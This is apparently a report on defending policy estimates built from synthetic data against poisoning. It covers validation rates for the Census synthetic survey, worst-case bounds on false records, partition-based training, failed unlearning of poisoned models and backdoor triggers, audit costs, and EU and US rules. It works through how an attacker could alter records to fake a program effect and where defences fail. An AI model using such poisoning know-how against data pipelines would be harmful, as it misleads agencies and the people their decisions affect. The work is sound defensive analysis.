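Census Bureau researchers built a fully synthetic prototype of the American Community Survey and measured how often it leads to the same conclusion as the real data. Their measurements are the best recent evidence on how much results are likely to change in a rerun when nobody has tampered with the data.

Freiman and colleagues first draw places from the real survey, then generate the other variables one at a time with decision trees, much as the tax project does. Households make this harder because a child's age has to fit the parent's, so the team generates a few key characteristics of household members together and fills in the rest for each person separately.

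The researchers compared results from three files: the Bureau's internal data, the synthetic prototype and the existing public-use microdata, which contains real answers with some details blurred. The test included about 1,700 modeled statistics, but almost 300 of these cannot be calculated from the public microdata because the Bureau has grouped or capped the necessary values. For each of the remaining 1,400 or so, the researchers recorded whether each file showed a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect or no significant effect at the 5% level. The synthetic data gave the same conclusion as the internal data 90% of the time, and the public microdata did so 94% of the time.

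That means about 140 conclusions differed in the synthetic data, compared with about 85 in the public microdata. Some of the differences may be trivial, since a tiny change can push a result across the 5% significance threshold. The test can also miss a difference that matters. If the effect of the original invented program fell from 10 points to 7.9, the ministry, which requires 8, would close the program. The test would still count the conclusion as preserved, because the effect would remain positive and significant.

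The 90% figure gives a rough idea of ordinary error. If about one conclusion in ten changes in a rerun of an untampered file, a single change is weak evidence of an attack. The figure is not the chance that a policy estimate is correct. It also can't show whether someone tampered with the internal data, because the researchers took those data to be true when they compared the synthetic file with them.

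The team's privacy test is also relevant to poisoning. They generated the data with and without certain records that an intruder could have traced to real households. In the three states they studied, the share of those records with a similar synthetic record in the same state changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. A single odd household seems to have little effect on the output, which suggests that a single odd false record might also have little effect. A pattern spread over hundreds of false records could have a larger effect, because the generator is designed to preserve patterns.

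The validation service planned alongside the prototype would use a lightly perturbed version of the internal data, which the Commerce Department's ban on noise may now prohibit. Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau interprets the ban as covering random perturbation. Results that outside researchers publish under their own names may be exempt, as work from the Bureau's secure research centers is, but the Bureau's public guidance does not make clear how it would treat the service.

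### When the real data are the false data

A rerun compares two files, and someone may have altered either one. The table shows four versions of an attack on data about the original hypothetical program, whose true effect is 10 points. The table leaves out privacy noise and random variation between synthetic files.

| What happened | Synthetic file | Validation server | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|
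| The provider lowered a rate in the generator | 8 | 10 | A gap, and the server is right |
| Someone edited the synthetic file | 8 | 10 | A gap, and the server is right |
| A clerk altered the source before the generator learned from it | 8 | 8 | No gap, and both are wrong |
| A clerk altered the source afterward | 10 | 8 | A gap, and the synthetic file is right |

In the third case, the check does harm because the two estimates match, which makes the analyst more confident in a false result. In the fourth case, she would be tempted to discard the correct figure, because people naturally trust real data over synthetic data.

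To avoid both mistakes, the agency should run the server on a signed copy of the source, so everyone knows which version produced the result. It also needs evidence from outside the database, such as payroll tax records for the same applicants. An analyst could not link these records herself on the tax prototype, because MacDonald and colleagues listed joining external datasets among the features still to be developed.

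### How much tampering would overturn the result

If the agency has no independent records, it can assume that some of its data are false and calculate the largest error they could have caused in the policy estimate. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), by the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski, shows how to do this. The method requires only an upper limit on how many records are false, not knowledge of which ones.

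Suppose that a share q of a group appears to be employed and that at most a share λ of the group's records are false. At one extreme, every false record describes a jobless person as employed, and at the other, every false record does the reverse. The true share of employed people must therefore lie between

q − λ and q + λ

with the limits cut off at 0% and 100%. For a program's effect, the worst case combines the lowest possible employment among the trained with the highest possible employment among the untrained.

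In the hypothetical program, which has no effect, someone altered 600 of 10,000 records so that 70% of the 3,000 trained people and 55.7% of the 7,000 untrained people appeared to be employed. The apparent effect on employment was 14.3 percentage points. The table shows the lowest true effect compatible with these data under different assumptions.

| Assumed limit on false records | Trained, at least | Untrained, at most | Effect, at least |
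|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 55.7% | 14.3 points |
| 6% of each group | 64% | 61.7% | 2.3 points |
| 10% of the trained, 4.3% of the untrained | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 600 records anywhere in the file | 50% | 55.7% | −5.7 points |

The attacker altered 300 records in each group, which is 10% of the smaller group and 4.3% of the larger one. Bounds calculated with those shares include the true effect of zero. An analyst who learned that 6% of the whole file was false might well apply 6% to each group and wrongly conclude that the program raised employment by at least 2.3 points. Subtracting about 2 points for sampling error would not correct this mistake, because the lower limit would still be slightly above zero.

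The last row is the safe choice when she knows only the total. It allows for the possibility that all 600 false records describe trainees, where each one distorts the estimate most. Outside information can narrow this range. If payroll records show that exactly 6,000 of the applicants have work, then for every jobless person falsely recorded as employed, an employed person must be falsely recorded as jobless. In that case, 600 false records could not have hidden a negative effect.

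Horowitz and Manski also derive narrower bounds for errors unrelated to the true outcome, such as random typing mistakes. The true share then lies between (q − λ)/(1 − λ) and q/(1 − λ). With λ at 6% in each group, the lowest possible effect would be 8.8 points, above the ministry's threshold of 8. An attacker picks records because of their outcomes, so an agency that suspects tampering should not use these bounds.

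The ministry can set the limit on false records by checking a random sample of entries against payroll records. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the ministry can be about 95% confident that at most 100 of the 10,000 entries are false. Those could account for at most 3.3 of the 14.3 points. In the altered file, the same check would find about 18 errors.

It can also report how many false records would change the decision. In this example, 189 false records among the trainees, or 1.9% of the file, would bring an apparent effect of 14.3 points below the threshold of 8. Readers can then judge whether that much tampering is plausible.

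Bounds are much less useful for averages of amounts such as income. If an income can be any size, one false record can move the average by any amount, so the bounds are infinite. The median is less sensitive to false records. If 6% of records are false, the true median must lie between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the recorded incomes. An agency worried about tampering could decide in advance to report a median or to cap very high values.

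The calculation applies to whichever data someone may have altered. If that is the source data, λ is a share of the source records, and the agency has to allow separately for the generator's error.

### Conclusions that depend on a few records

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager took up the related question of how few records would have to be removed to reverse a study's conclusion. Testing every possible set is impractical, since a file of 10,000 records has about 50 million pairs and over 160 billion triples. Their method estimates each record's influence on the result, ranks the records and adds up the largest influences until the predicted change is big enough to reverse the conclusion. The analyst then removes those records and reruns the analysis to check the prediction.

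They tried this on several well-known studies, including a trial of small loans in Mexico by Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman (2015) with about 16,500 households. The original estimate was that access to the loans lowered a household's business profit by about $4.50 every two weeks, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Removing a single household made the estimate positive. Removing 15, fewer than one in a thousand, made it positive and statistically significant.

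The change of sign matters little by itself, because the estimate was too close to zero for anyone to draw a conclusion from its sign. The second result is more worrying, because someone who could quietly delete 15 records could have turned a null result into evidence for subsidizing loans. This is possible because business profits vary so much that a few households dominate the average. Broderick and colleagues found other results that were much more robust, and they show that a small standard error does not guarantee robustness.

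These were ordinary studies of real records. A generator might smooth away a few extreme households or reproduce them several times, so the analyst should run the test on both the source data and the synthetic file.

The test can make a result look more reliable than it is if an attacker changes records instead of deleting them. In the invented program that has no effect, an analyst would have to remove 968 employed trainees, or 9% of the file, to eliminate the false effect of 14.3 points, so she might consider the result solid. But the attacker created the whole effect by altering 6% of the file, and could also have done so by altering 429 trainees' records. Removing an employed trainee only takes away a success, while relabeling her as jobless also adds a failure. The Horowitz and Manski bounds are therefore the better guide to tampering for yes-or-no outcomes, and the removal test is more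 useful for outcomes measured as amounts.

### Training on separate parts of the data

An agency can limit the effect of false records in advance instead of measuring how far they could have moved the result. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi describe one way in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021). The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. A false record can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it.

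Suppose that an agency trains 25 models to predict whether an applicant will find work. For one applicant, 19 models predict that she will and 6 predict that she won't. An attacker would have to change 7 of the 19 votes to reverse the answer, so false records in any 6 parts cannot do it. In general, if the winning answer has a votes and the other has b, the prediction is safe as long as the number of affected parts is less than

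(a − b) / 2

This mathematical guarantee holds for any kind of poison, but it depends on how the agency assigns records to parts. Altering one record affects only one part if the agency assigns records by an applicant number that the attacker cannot change. If the assignment depends on the record's contents, an altered record can move from one part to another, affecting both.

The evidence comes from image classification. With a training set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the predictions for at least half of the test images would withstand more than 500 added images. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, which are harder to classify, the figure was only nine. Each model is trained on little data, so on a hard task the models disagree more and the vote margin is small.

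The same idea works for a policy estimate if the analyst calculates it separately in each part and takes the median. Suppose someone has added five false incomes of $1 million to the invented program. If the analyst divides the file into 21 parts, at least 16 are clean, so the median must lie within the range of the clean parts' estimates, however large the false incomes are.

The method does little against hundreds of small changes. To guarantee that the median withstands 600 altered records, the analyst would need more than 1,200 parts, each with about eight people, which is too few for a useful estimate. With 21 parts, each would contain nearly 30 false records. Every part would then show a false effect, and so would the median.

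Synthetic data can void the guarantee. If one generator was trained on the altered source and produced the whole synthetic file, splitting that file afterward gives no protection, because every part contains the false relationship. All 25 models might then produce the same wrong answer, and the formula would assign it the highest possible rating.

The agency has to divide the source data before it trains any generator. It can then train a separate generator on each part and a separate downstream model on each generator's output, so that one false source record can again affect only one vote. But each generator then learns from only a fraction of the data, and rare groups may be missing from some parts. For text, the agency would need different language models, preferably from different developers. Even those may not be independent, since developers often train on the same web pages.

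### What to do after a failed check

Suppose the ministry compares its database with payroll records and finds that many trainees recorded as employed had no wages. There seems to be no published account of an agency recovering from poisoned synthetic data, so the following steps are inferred from how the pipeline works.

1. Freeze the release. Stop distributing the synthetic file, stop any training that uses it and tell the people who rely on the estimate. Keep the suspect files as evidence.
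2. Find the last version of the source that someone has checked against outside records.
3. Regenerate the synthetic data from that version, with a new random seed.
4. Retrain every model that learned from the old file.
5. Re-estimate the effect using the analysis planned at the start.
6. Publish a correction with the old and new estimates.

The second step is difficult because a signed version may already contain the false records. If the clerk altered the database on February 20, the ministry has to restore a copy from before that date and check each update made since that copy before adding it again. If no reliable copy exists, the ministry should withdraw the estimate or replace it with bounds.

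Partial repairs can also mislead. If the ministry found and corrected only half of the false records in each group, the invented program with no effect would still appear to raise employment by 7.1 points. That is a plausible effect for a decent program, so it would raise less suspicion than 14.3 points.

If the ministry keeps to the planned analysis, it can't use the correction to choose a more convenient answer. It should make any other improvements separately and report what each one changed.

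Privacy complicates the repair. The tax project decided not to release a synthetic file for 2015 because a traditional file for that year already existed, and two versions of the same data give an intruder more information. A corrected synthetic file raises the same concern, since outsiders already have the old one and the agency cannot recall their copies. Reruns on a validation server also use up the privacy budget. An agency would be wise to reserve some of it for incidents, or it may not have enough left to check its correction.

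The correction should explain which estimates and decisions relied on the old file, how many records were false and what remains unknown. For the invented program with no effect, it would state that the estimate has fallen from 14.3 points to about zero. It need not name a culprit, because the new estimate matters to the ministry's decision regardless of whether the cause was sabotage or a programming error.

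### Whether a model can unlearn the poison

Retraining a decision tree or a regression takes seconds or minutes, so an agency has no reason to avoid it. Retraining a large neural network can be very expensive. Machine unlearning is a group of methods for removing the influence of particular training examples without retraining from scratch. These methods were first developed so that companies could comply with requests to delete personal data.

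*Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, describes a way to remove training examples exactly. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions, much as Levine and Feizi do. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. This takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining everything if the false records are all in one of 20 parts, but saves nothing if they are spread over all 20. The method helps only if the developer divided the data before the first training run.

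Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, for example by training it briefly on the remaining data or by pushing its parameters away from what it learned from the bad examples. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). The methods failed to remove the effects of the different kinds of poison, even though the researchers identified every poisoned example and allowed fairly generous computing time. They concluded that unlearning currently offers little advantage over retraining.

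An agency will rarely know every poisoned example. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues studied this situation in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), using image classifiers. Most methods worked only when most of the altered examples had been identified. Retraining from scratch had the same weakness, because the undetected examples poisoned the new model too. One method, which weakens the parameters most important to the known bad examples, had limited success when only a small portion of the altered examples was known.

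Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup improved that method in *Potion* (2024). On two image collections with planted triggers, the improved version removed about 94% of the poison's effect when the defender had found only some of the poisoned images, while retraining without those images removed about 41%. This advantage probably depends on the trigger. All the poisoned images shared the same signal, so a few of them were enough to reveal which parameters responded to it. A false relationship between training and employment has no such signal, and the parameters that store it may be the same ones that store genuine relationships.

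None of these experiments used policy records or a generator of synthetic tables. For now, an agency that trained its own model should retrain it on verified data. If the fault lies in an outside developer's language model, the agency usually cannot retrain it or identify the bad examples, but it can switch to another model and generate the text again. Unlearning would not repair the synthetic files the old model has already generated, so the agency would have to replace those anyway.

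## What the safeguards cost and how to choose among them

All of these checks and repairs take staff time, computing or data that an agency could use for something else. Few of the studies behind them report what a safeguard costs to run. The IRS manual section on AI governance dated February 10 (IRS, 2026) requires a cost analysis for the IRS's highest-impact uses of AI but gives no amounts. An agency therefore has to work out its own figures. The examples below use the invented job-training program and assume staff time costs $50 an hour.

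### Where the burden falls

| Cost | In the invented program | When it becomes serious |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Looking up 300 applicants in payroll records, at 10 minutes each, takes 50 hours ($2,500) | When people have to read long texts |
| Computing | Running the three-number generator 25 times takes seconds | When each run means training a neural network: 25 runs of 8 hours take 200 hours |
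| Storage | Daily copies of a 5-megabyte file fill less than 2 gigabytes a year | When the file covers a whole country, or the law limits how long the agency may keep it |
| Delay | The ministry waits a month for payroll records | When a budget vote will not wait |
| Trusted data | Holding back 770 of the 10,000 records raises the standard error of the effect by 4% | When a group has only a few dozen members |
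| Privacy budget | Reserving a fifth of the budget for checks raises the noise in every other result by 25% | When results concern small groups or large amounts of money |

Delay can easily be the largest of these costs. If the program trains 5,000 people a year at $2,000 each, the ministry spends about $830,000 a month on it. Waiting a month to close a useless program would cost over 300 times as much as the payroll lookups. The lookups need only the source data, so staff can do them while the provider is building the generator.

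Storage is cheap, but every old copy is another confidential file that someone could steal. Deleting too early is also risky. The IRS keeps documentation of an AI use for as long as the use lasts plus three years, but its retention schedule for prompt logs is one year. If an agency on that schedule learned after 18 months that a language model had been poisoned, the prompts used to generate its synthetic case notes could be gone while estimates based on those notes were still in use.

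Some safeguards reduce precision instead of costing money. The median of estimates from 21 separate parts of the source has a standard error roughly a quarter larger than that of a single estimate from the whole file. Losing about a third of the agency's records would have the same effect.

### Reading the flagged texts

If 200 of 10,000 texts are poisoned, the perplexity filter that Liang and colleagues tested flags about 1,390 texts, of which 58 are poisoned. Reading the flagged texts at five minutes each takes about 116 hours and costs $5,800, or two hours and $100 for each poisoned text found.

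Without the filter, a reader who picked texts at random would need about four hours to find each poisoned one, so the filter only doubles the rate at which the reader finds them. Reading all 10,000 texts would take about 833 hours.

If the agency can generate the texts again with another model, it needs to know only whether the collection is poisoned. A random sample of about 150 texts has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 200 poisoned texts and takes 12 or 13 hours to read. A random sample of 70 flagged texts has the same chance and takes six hours. Both estimates assume that the reader recognizes any poisoned text in the sample.

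Random sampling takes far longer to find poisoned texts when they are rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 texts were poisoned, the agency would need to read a random sample of about 2,600, which would take 216 hours. But ten wrong labels could change the program's estimated effect by only about 0.2 points, so the agency could reasonably decide not to look for them.

### Privacy against auditing

Because synthetic data keep the real records private, recipients cannot compare the two to look for tampering. Liu and colleagues suggest three checks that do not require full access to the real records: tracking provenance, auditing the generator's settings, and testing the finished file for consistency. They did not evaluate these checks. The table adds other options and shows what an agency gives up with each.

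| Way to check | Who sees real records, besides the owner | What the agency gives up |
|---|---|---|
| An independent auditor with legal access | The auditor | Some privacy, since another office could leak the records |
| A validation server | Nobody | Accuracy, because of the noise, and part of the privacy budget |
| A verification server, which reports only whether an estimate is about right | Nobody | Knowledge of how large the error is |
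| Signed records of each step | Nobody | Any test of whether the data were true to begin with |
| Another agency's published tables | Nobody | Any test of relationships that the tables omit |
| Records of applicants who agree to share them | The recipient | A representative sample, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse |

The conflict is greatest for small groups, which need the most privacy and whose data is the easiest to falsify. For the invented program's 40 rural applicants, a validation server's results would be too noisy to be useful as a check, even if the server used its whole privacy budget on them. An auditor with access to payroll records could look up all 40 people in less than seven hours, and the results would have no noise.

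An auditor is therefore usually the best choice for a high-stakes decision, provided that the ministry does not choose the sample or edit the findings. The auditor can protect privacy by publishing very little, such as whether the true effect is above the ministry's threshold of 8 points. Outsiders then have to trust the auditor. They also have to trust the payroll records, which someone could have falsified too, though an attacker would have to break into a second agency.

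Legal access can be hard to arrange. VDE, a German technology association, describes a similar problem with notified bodies, the organizations that check some AI systems against EU law: their access to a developer's data is hard to reconcile with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Notified bodies would not solve the ministry's problem anyway, because the list of sensitive uses they may check under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains only biometric systems, such as face recognition. An agency that wants an outside auditor for a benefits model has to find its own.

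### European rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, names data poisoning and requires developers to take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. It also covers poisoned components that someone else trained, which would include a language model that an agency buys. The article requires systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties", but that phrase arguably excludes a clerk or contractor with permission to edit the data, so this requirement may protect less well against insiders.

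Article 10 requires developers to manage the origin and preparation of their data, and the data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. On a plain reading, these requirements cover synthetic data used to train the system.

Both articles apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and neither applies yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. The European Union has since moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and decisions on benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if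 their design doesn't change.

A tool that estimates the effect of a policy is probably not high-risk. This is an inference from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19. The part on sensitive uses, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether a person is eligible for a benefit or service. All its examples of high-risk systems in that category concern particular people. The closest example to policy analysis is in the credit category, where simulations of how customers would react to new prices may fall outside the rules. Freshfields, another law firm, also finds that, across the draft, AI is high-risk where it materially influences decisions about individuals.

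The classification would change if the ministry used a model to decide who gets a training place, because the draft guidelines count employment and training services as essential. The model could still be high-risk if a caseworker made the final decision, since the draft classifies even a system that only recommends whether to grant unemployment benefits as high-risk. So a model that helps to refuse one applicant would have to meet Articles 10 and 15, but an estimate used to close the program to 5,000 people a year probably would not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

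Two smaller duties already apply. Organizations that develop or use AI must help their staff learn about it. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that machines can detect. For systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026, developers have until December 2 to do this. The marks could help an agency recognize synthetic text, though not synthetic tables.

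### American rules

The IRS policy binds the agency's employees, contractors and vendors. Its definition of AI includes any machine learning, however simple, but excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The tax project's decision-tree generator would therefore count as AI, but a tax calculator would not.

Research that does not affect the agency's operations needs no approval for operational use. Other uses of AI need a responsible official's approval and an entry in an inventory. Once a system is in operation, its models and datasets, including AI-generated data, need entries too. An agency could turn these entries into a provenance record by adding hashes and signatures.

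The strictest requirements apply to what the White House budget office (OMB) calls "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect, for example, someone's access to jobs, credit or government programs. High-impact systems need testing before use, continued monitoring and an assessment of the quality of their data, with an independent review. Only the Treasury's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for the IRS.

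This definition may cover more policy analysis than the EU's. If a US agency closed a program because an AI-generated estimate fell below a fixed threshold, the estimate would arguably be a principal basis for ending people's access to the program. The manual's list of uses presumed to be high-impact does not include such a case, but the list is not exhaustive. A revenue estimate that Congress weighs as one of many factors would fit the definition less easily.

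According to the IRS's summary of OMB memorandum M-25-22, federal agencies' contracts must also require AI vendors to provide documentation and to give notice before adding new AI features. Notice matters to an agency that generates text through an online service, because the vendor could replace the model halfway through a project.

Contracts for language models must make the vendor pay for removing a model that breaks the government's rules on political neutrality. Those rules forbid developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, so they might not cover bias that an outsider planted. An agency could ask for a similar clause on poisoned training data.

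| Rule | Status | Whom it concerns | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Binding law, not yet in application | Developers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses |
| AI Act, staff knowledge and marking of output | Binding law | Developers, and for staff knowledge also users | In application, with a delay to December 2, 2026 for marking by older systems |
| Draft guidelines of the European Commission | Guidance | Developers, users and regulators | Draft of May 19, 2026 |
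| AI policy of the IRS | Binding within the agency | Employees, contractors and vendors | February 10, 2026 |
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | Binding on agencies, and on vendors through contracts | Federal agencies that buy AI | Published April 3, 2025 |
| Joint guidance from the NSA and its partners | Guidance | Organizations that use AI | May 2025 |

The binding rules largely let the agency decide how much protection to use. The AI Act requires security measures that suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the IRS policy calls for risk management in proportion to the expected risk.

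### A method for choosing

An agency can start with what it would lose by acting on a wrong estimate. Let L be that loss, C the cost of a safeguard, and d the share of wrong estimates that the safeguard would catch in time. The safeguard pays for itself if the chance of a wrong estimate is higher than

p = C / (L × d)

The agency only needs to know whether the chance is likely to be above p. The next table gives a minimum set of safeguards for a small agency, with assumed hours.

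| Minimum set | Hours |
|---|---|
| Keep an export of the source data that nobody can edit, and deposit its hash with another office | 2 |
| Write down the analysis and the decision threshold in advance, and let the other office choose the random seed | 6 |
| Compare the main relationship in the source and synthetic files | 4 |
| Look up 300 random records in an independent source | 50 |
| Calculate how many false records would reverse the decision | 8 |
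| Total | 70 |

At $50 an hour, the set costs $3,500. If it catches half of all wrong estimates, the break-even chance depends on the money at stake:

| Loss from a wrong decision | Break-even chance of a wrong estimate |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.07% |
| $1 million | 0.7% |
| $200,000 | 3.5% |
| $20,000 | 35% |

With only $20,000 at stake, the agency should probably skip the payroll lookups, which account for most of the cost. A wrong decision can also do harm that isn't financial. If the ministry wrongly closed the original program, which raises employment by 10 points, about 500 fewer people a year would find work.

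The number of outside parties matters next, because each one adds to the chance of a wrong estimate. If each contractor independently has a 1% chance of causing a serious error, by accident or on purpose, the chance that at least one of five will do so is nearly 5%. An agency with several contractors should have each of them sign its work and have someone else rerun the most important steps. An agency that does everything itself can skip most of the signatures, but it needs an outsider to check its source data, because otherwise nobody outside the agency could tell if it had altered them.

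Finally, the choice of safeguards depends on whether anyone can check the result against real data. If an analyst can rerun her estimate on the confidential records, she should do that before paying for more elaborate tests. If nobody can, the agency should use the synthetic data to explore ideas and develop code, not to decide a program's future.

A national statistical agency, whose files feed many decisions, needs more than the minimum set:

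- a signed manifest for every file, and a second run of the generator by an office with legal access
- a validation server, with part of the privacy budget reserved for incidents
- comparisons of all pairs of variables, and of three at a time for the groups that decisions are likely to affect
- an auditor who can match records with another agency's
- a rehearsed procedure for withdrawing a file and correcting the estimates based on it

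Other safeguards are worth adding only where they fit the use. For example, backdoor tests suit a neural network that judges individual cases, and separate generators for separate parts of the data suit an estimate that a few false incomes could distort.

### Is the threat worth the burden?

The first argument against extra safeguards is that there is no confirmed case of an attack in which poisoned synthetic data changed a public decision. Agencies are also short of staff, and time spent on security leaves less for improving the data. In 70 hours, the ministry could make 15-minute calls to 280 applicants who had not reported whether they found work. In some evaluations, those calls would reduce the likely error more than any test for tampering would.

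The European Union justified this year's changes to the AI Act partly by citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected". But it attributed the burden to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments, so the burden is weak evidence of how much it costs to check data.

Supporters of the safeguards can reply that they also catch ordinary mistakes, which happen even without an attacker. A hash check shows when someone has used last year's file, comparing the synthetic file with its source exposes a faulty generator, and payroll lookups find typing errors as well as lies.

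Counting ordinary mistakes as well as attacks can change whether safeguards are worth buying. Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.1% and the chance of a serious ordinary mistake is 3%. For a decision worth $1 million, the minimum set breaks even when the chance of a problem is 0.7%, so it would not be worth buying against attacks alone. With mistakes included, it is worth more than four times its cost. The 3% is only an assumption, but the set would still be worth buying at 1%.

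The reply does not work for every safeguard. Backdoor tests, filters for poisoned text and secret random seeds do little about honest mistakes. An honest team can also find most of its errors with an ordinary log, so managing signatures mainly protects against people who would falsify the log. The skeptics are right that these measures are justified only if there is a plausible attacker, such as a contractor with a stake in the result or a well-funded opponent of the program. The supporters have the better argument for the minimum set, except where very little depends on the decision.

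An agency can replace the assumed 3% with its own rate by recording every serious error that the checks find. It should not drop the checks too soon if they find nothing, because even after 20 releases with no serious error found, the true rate of errors that the checks can catch could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.
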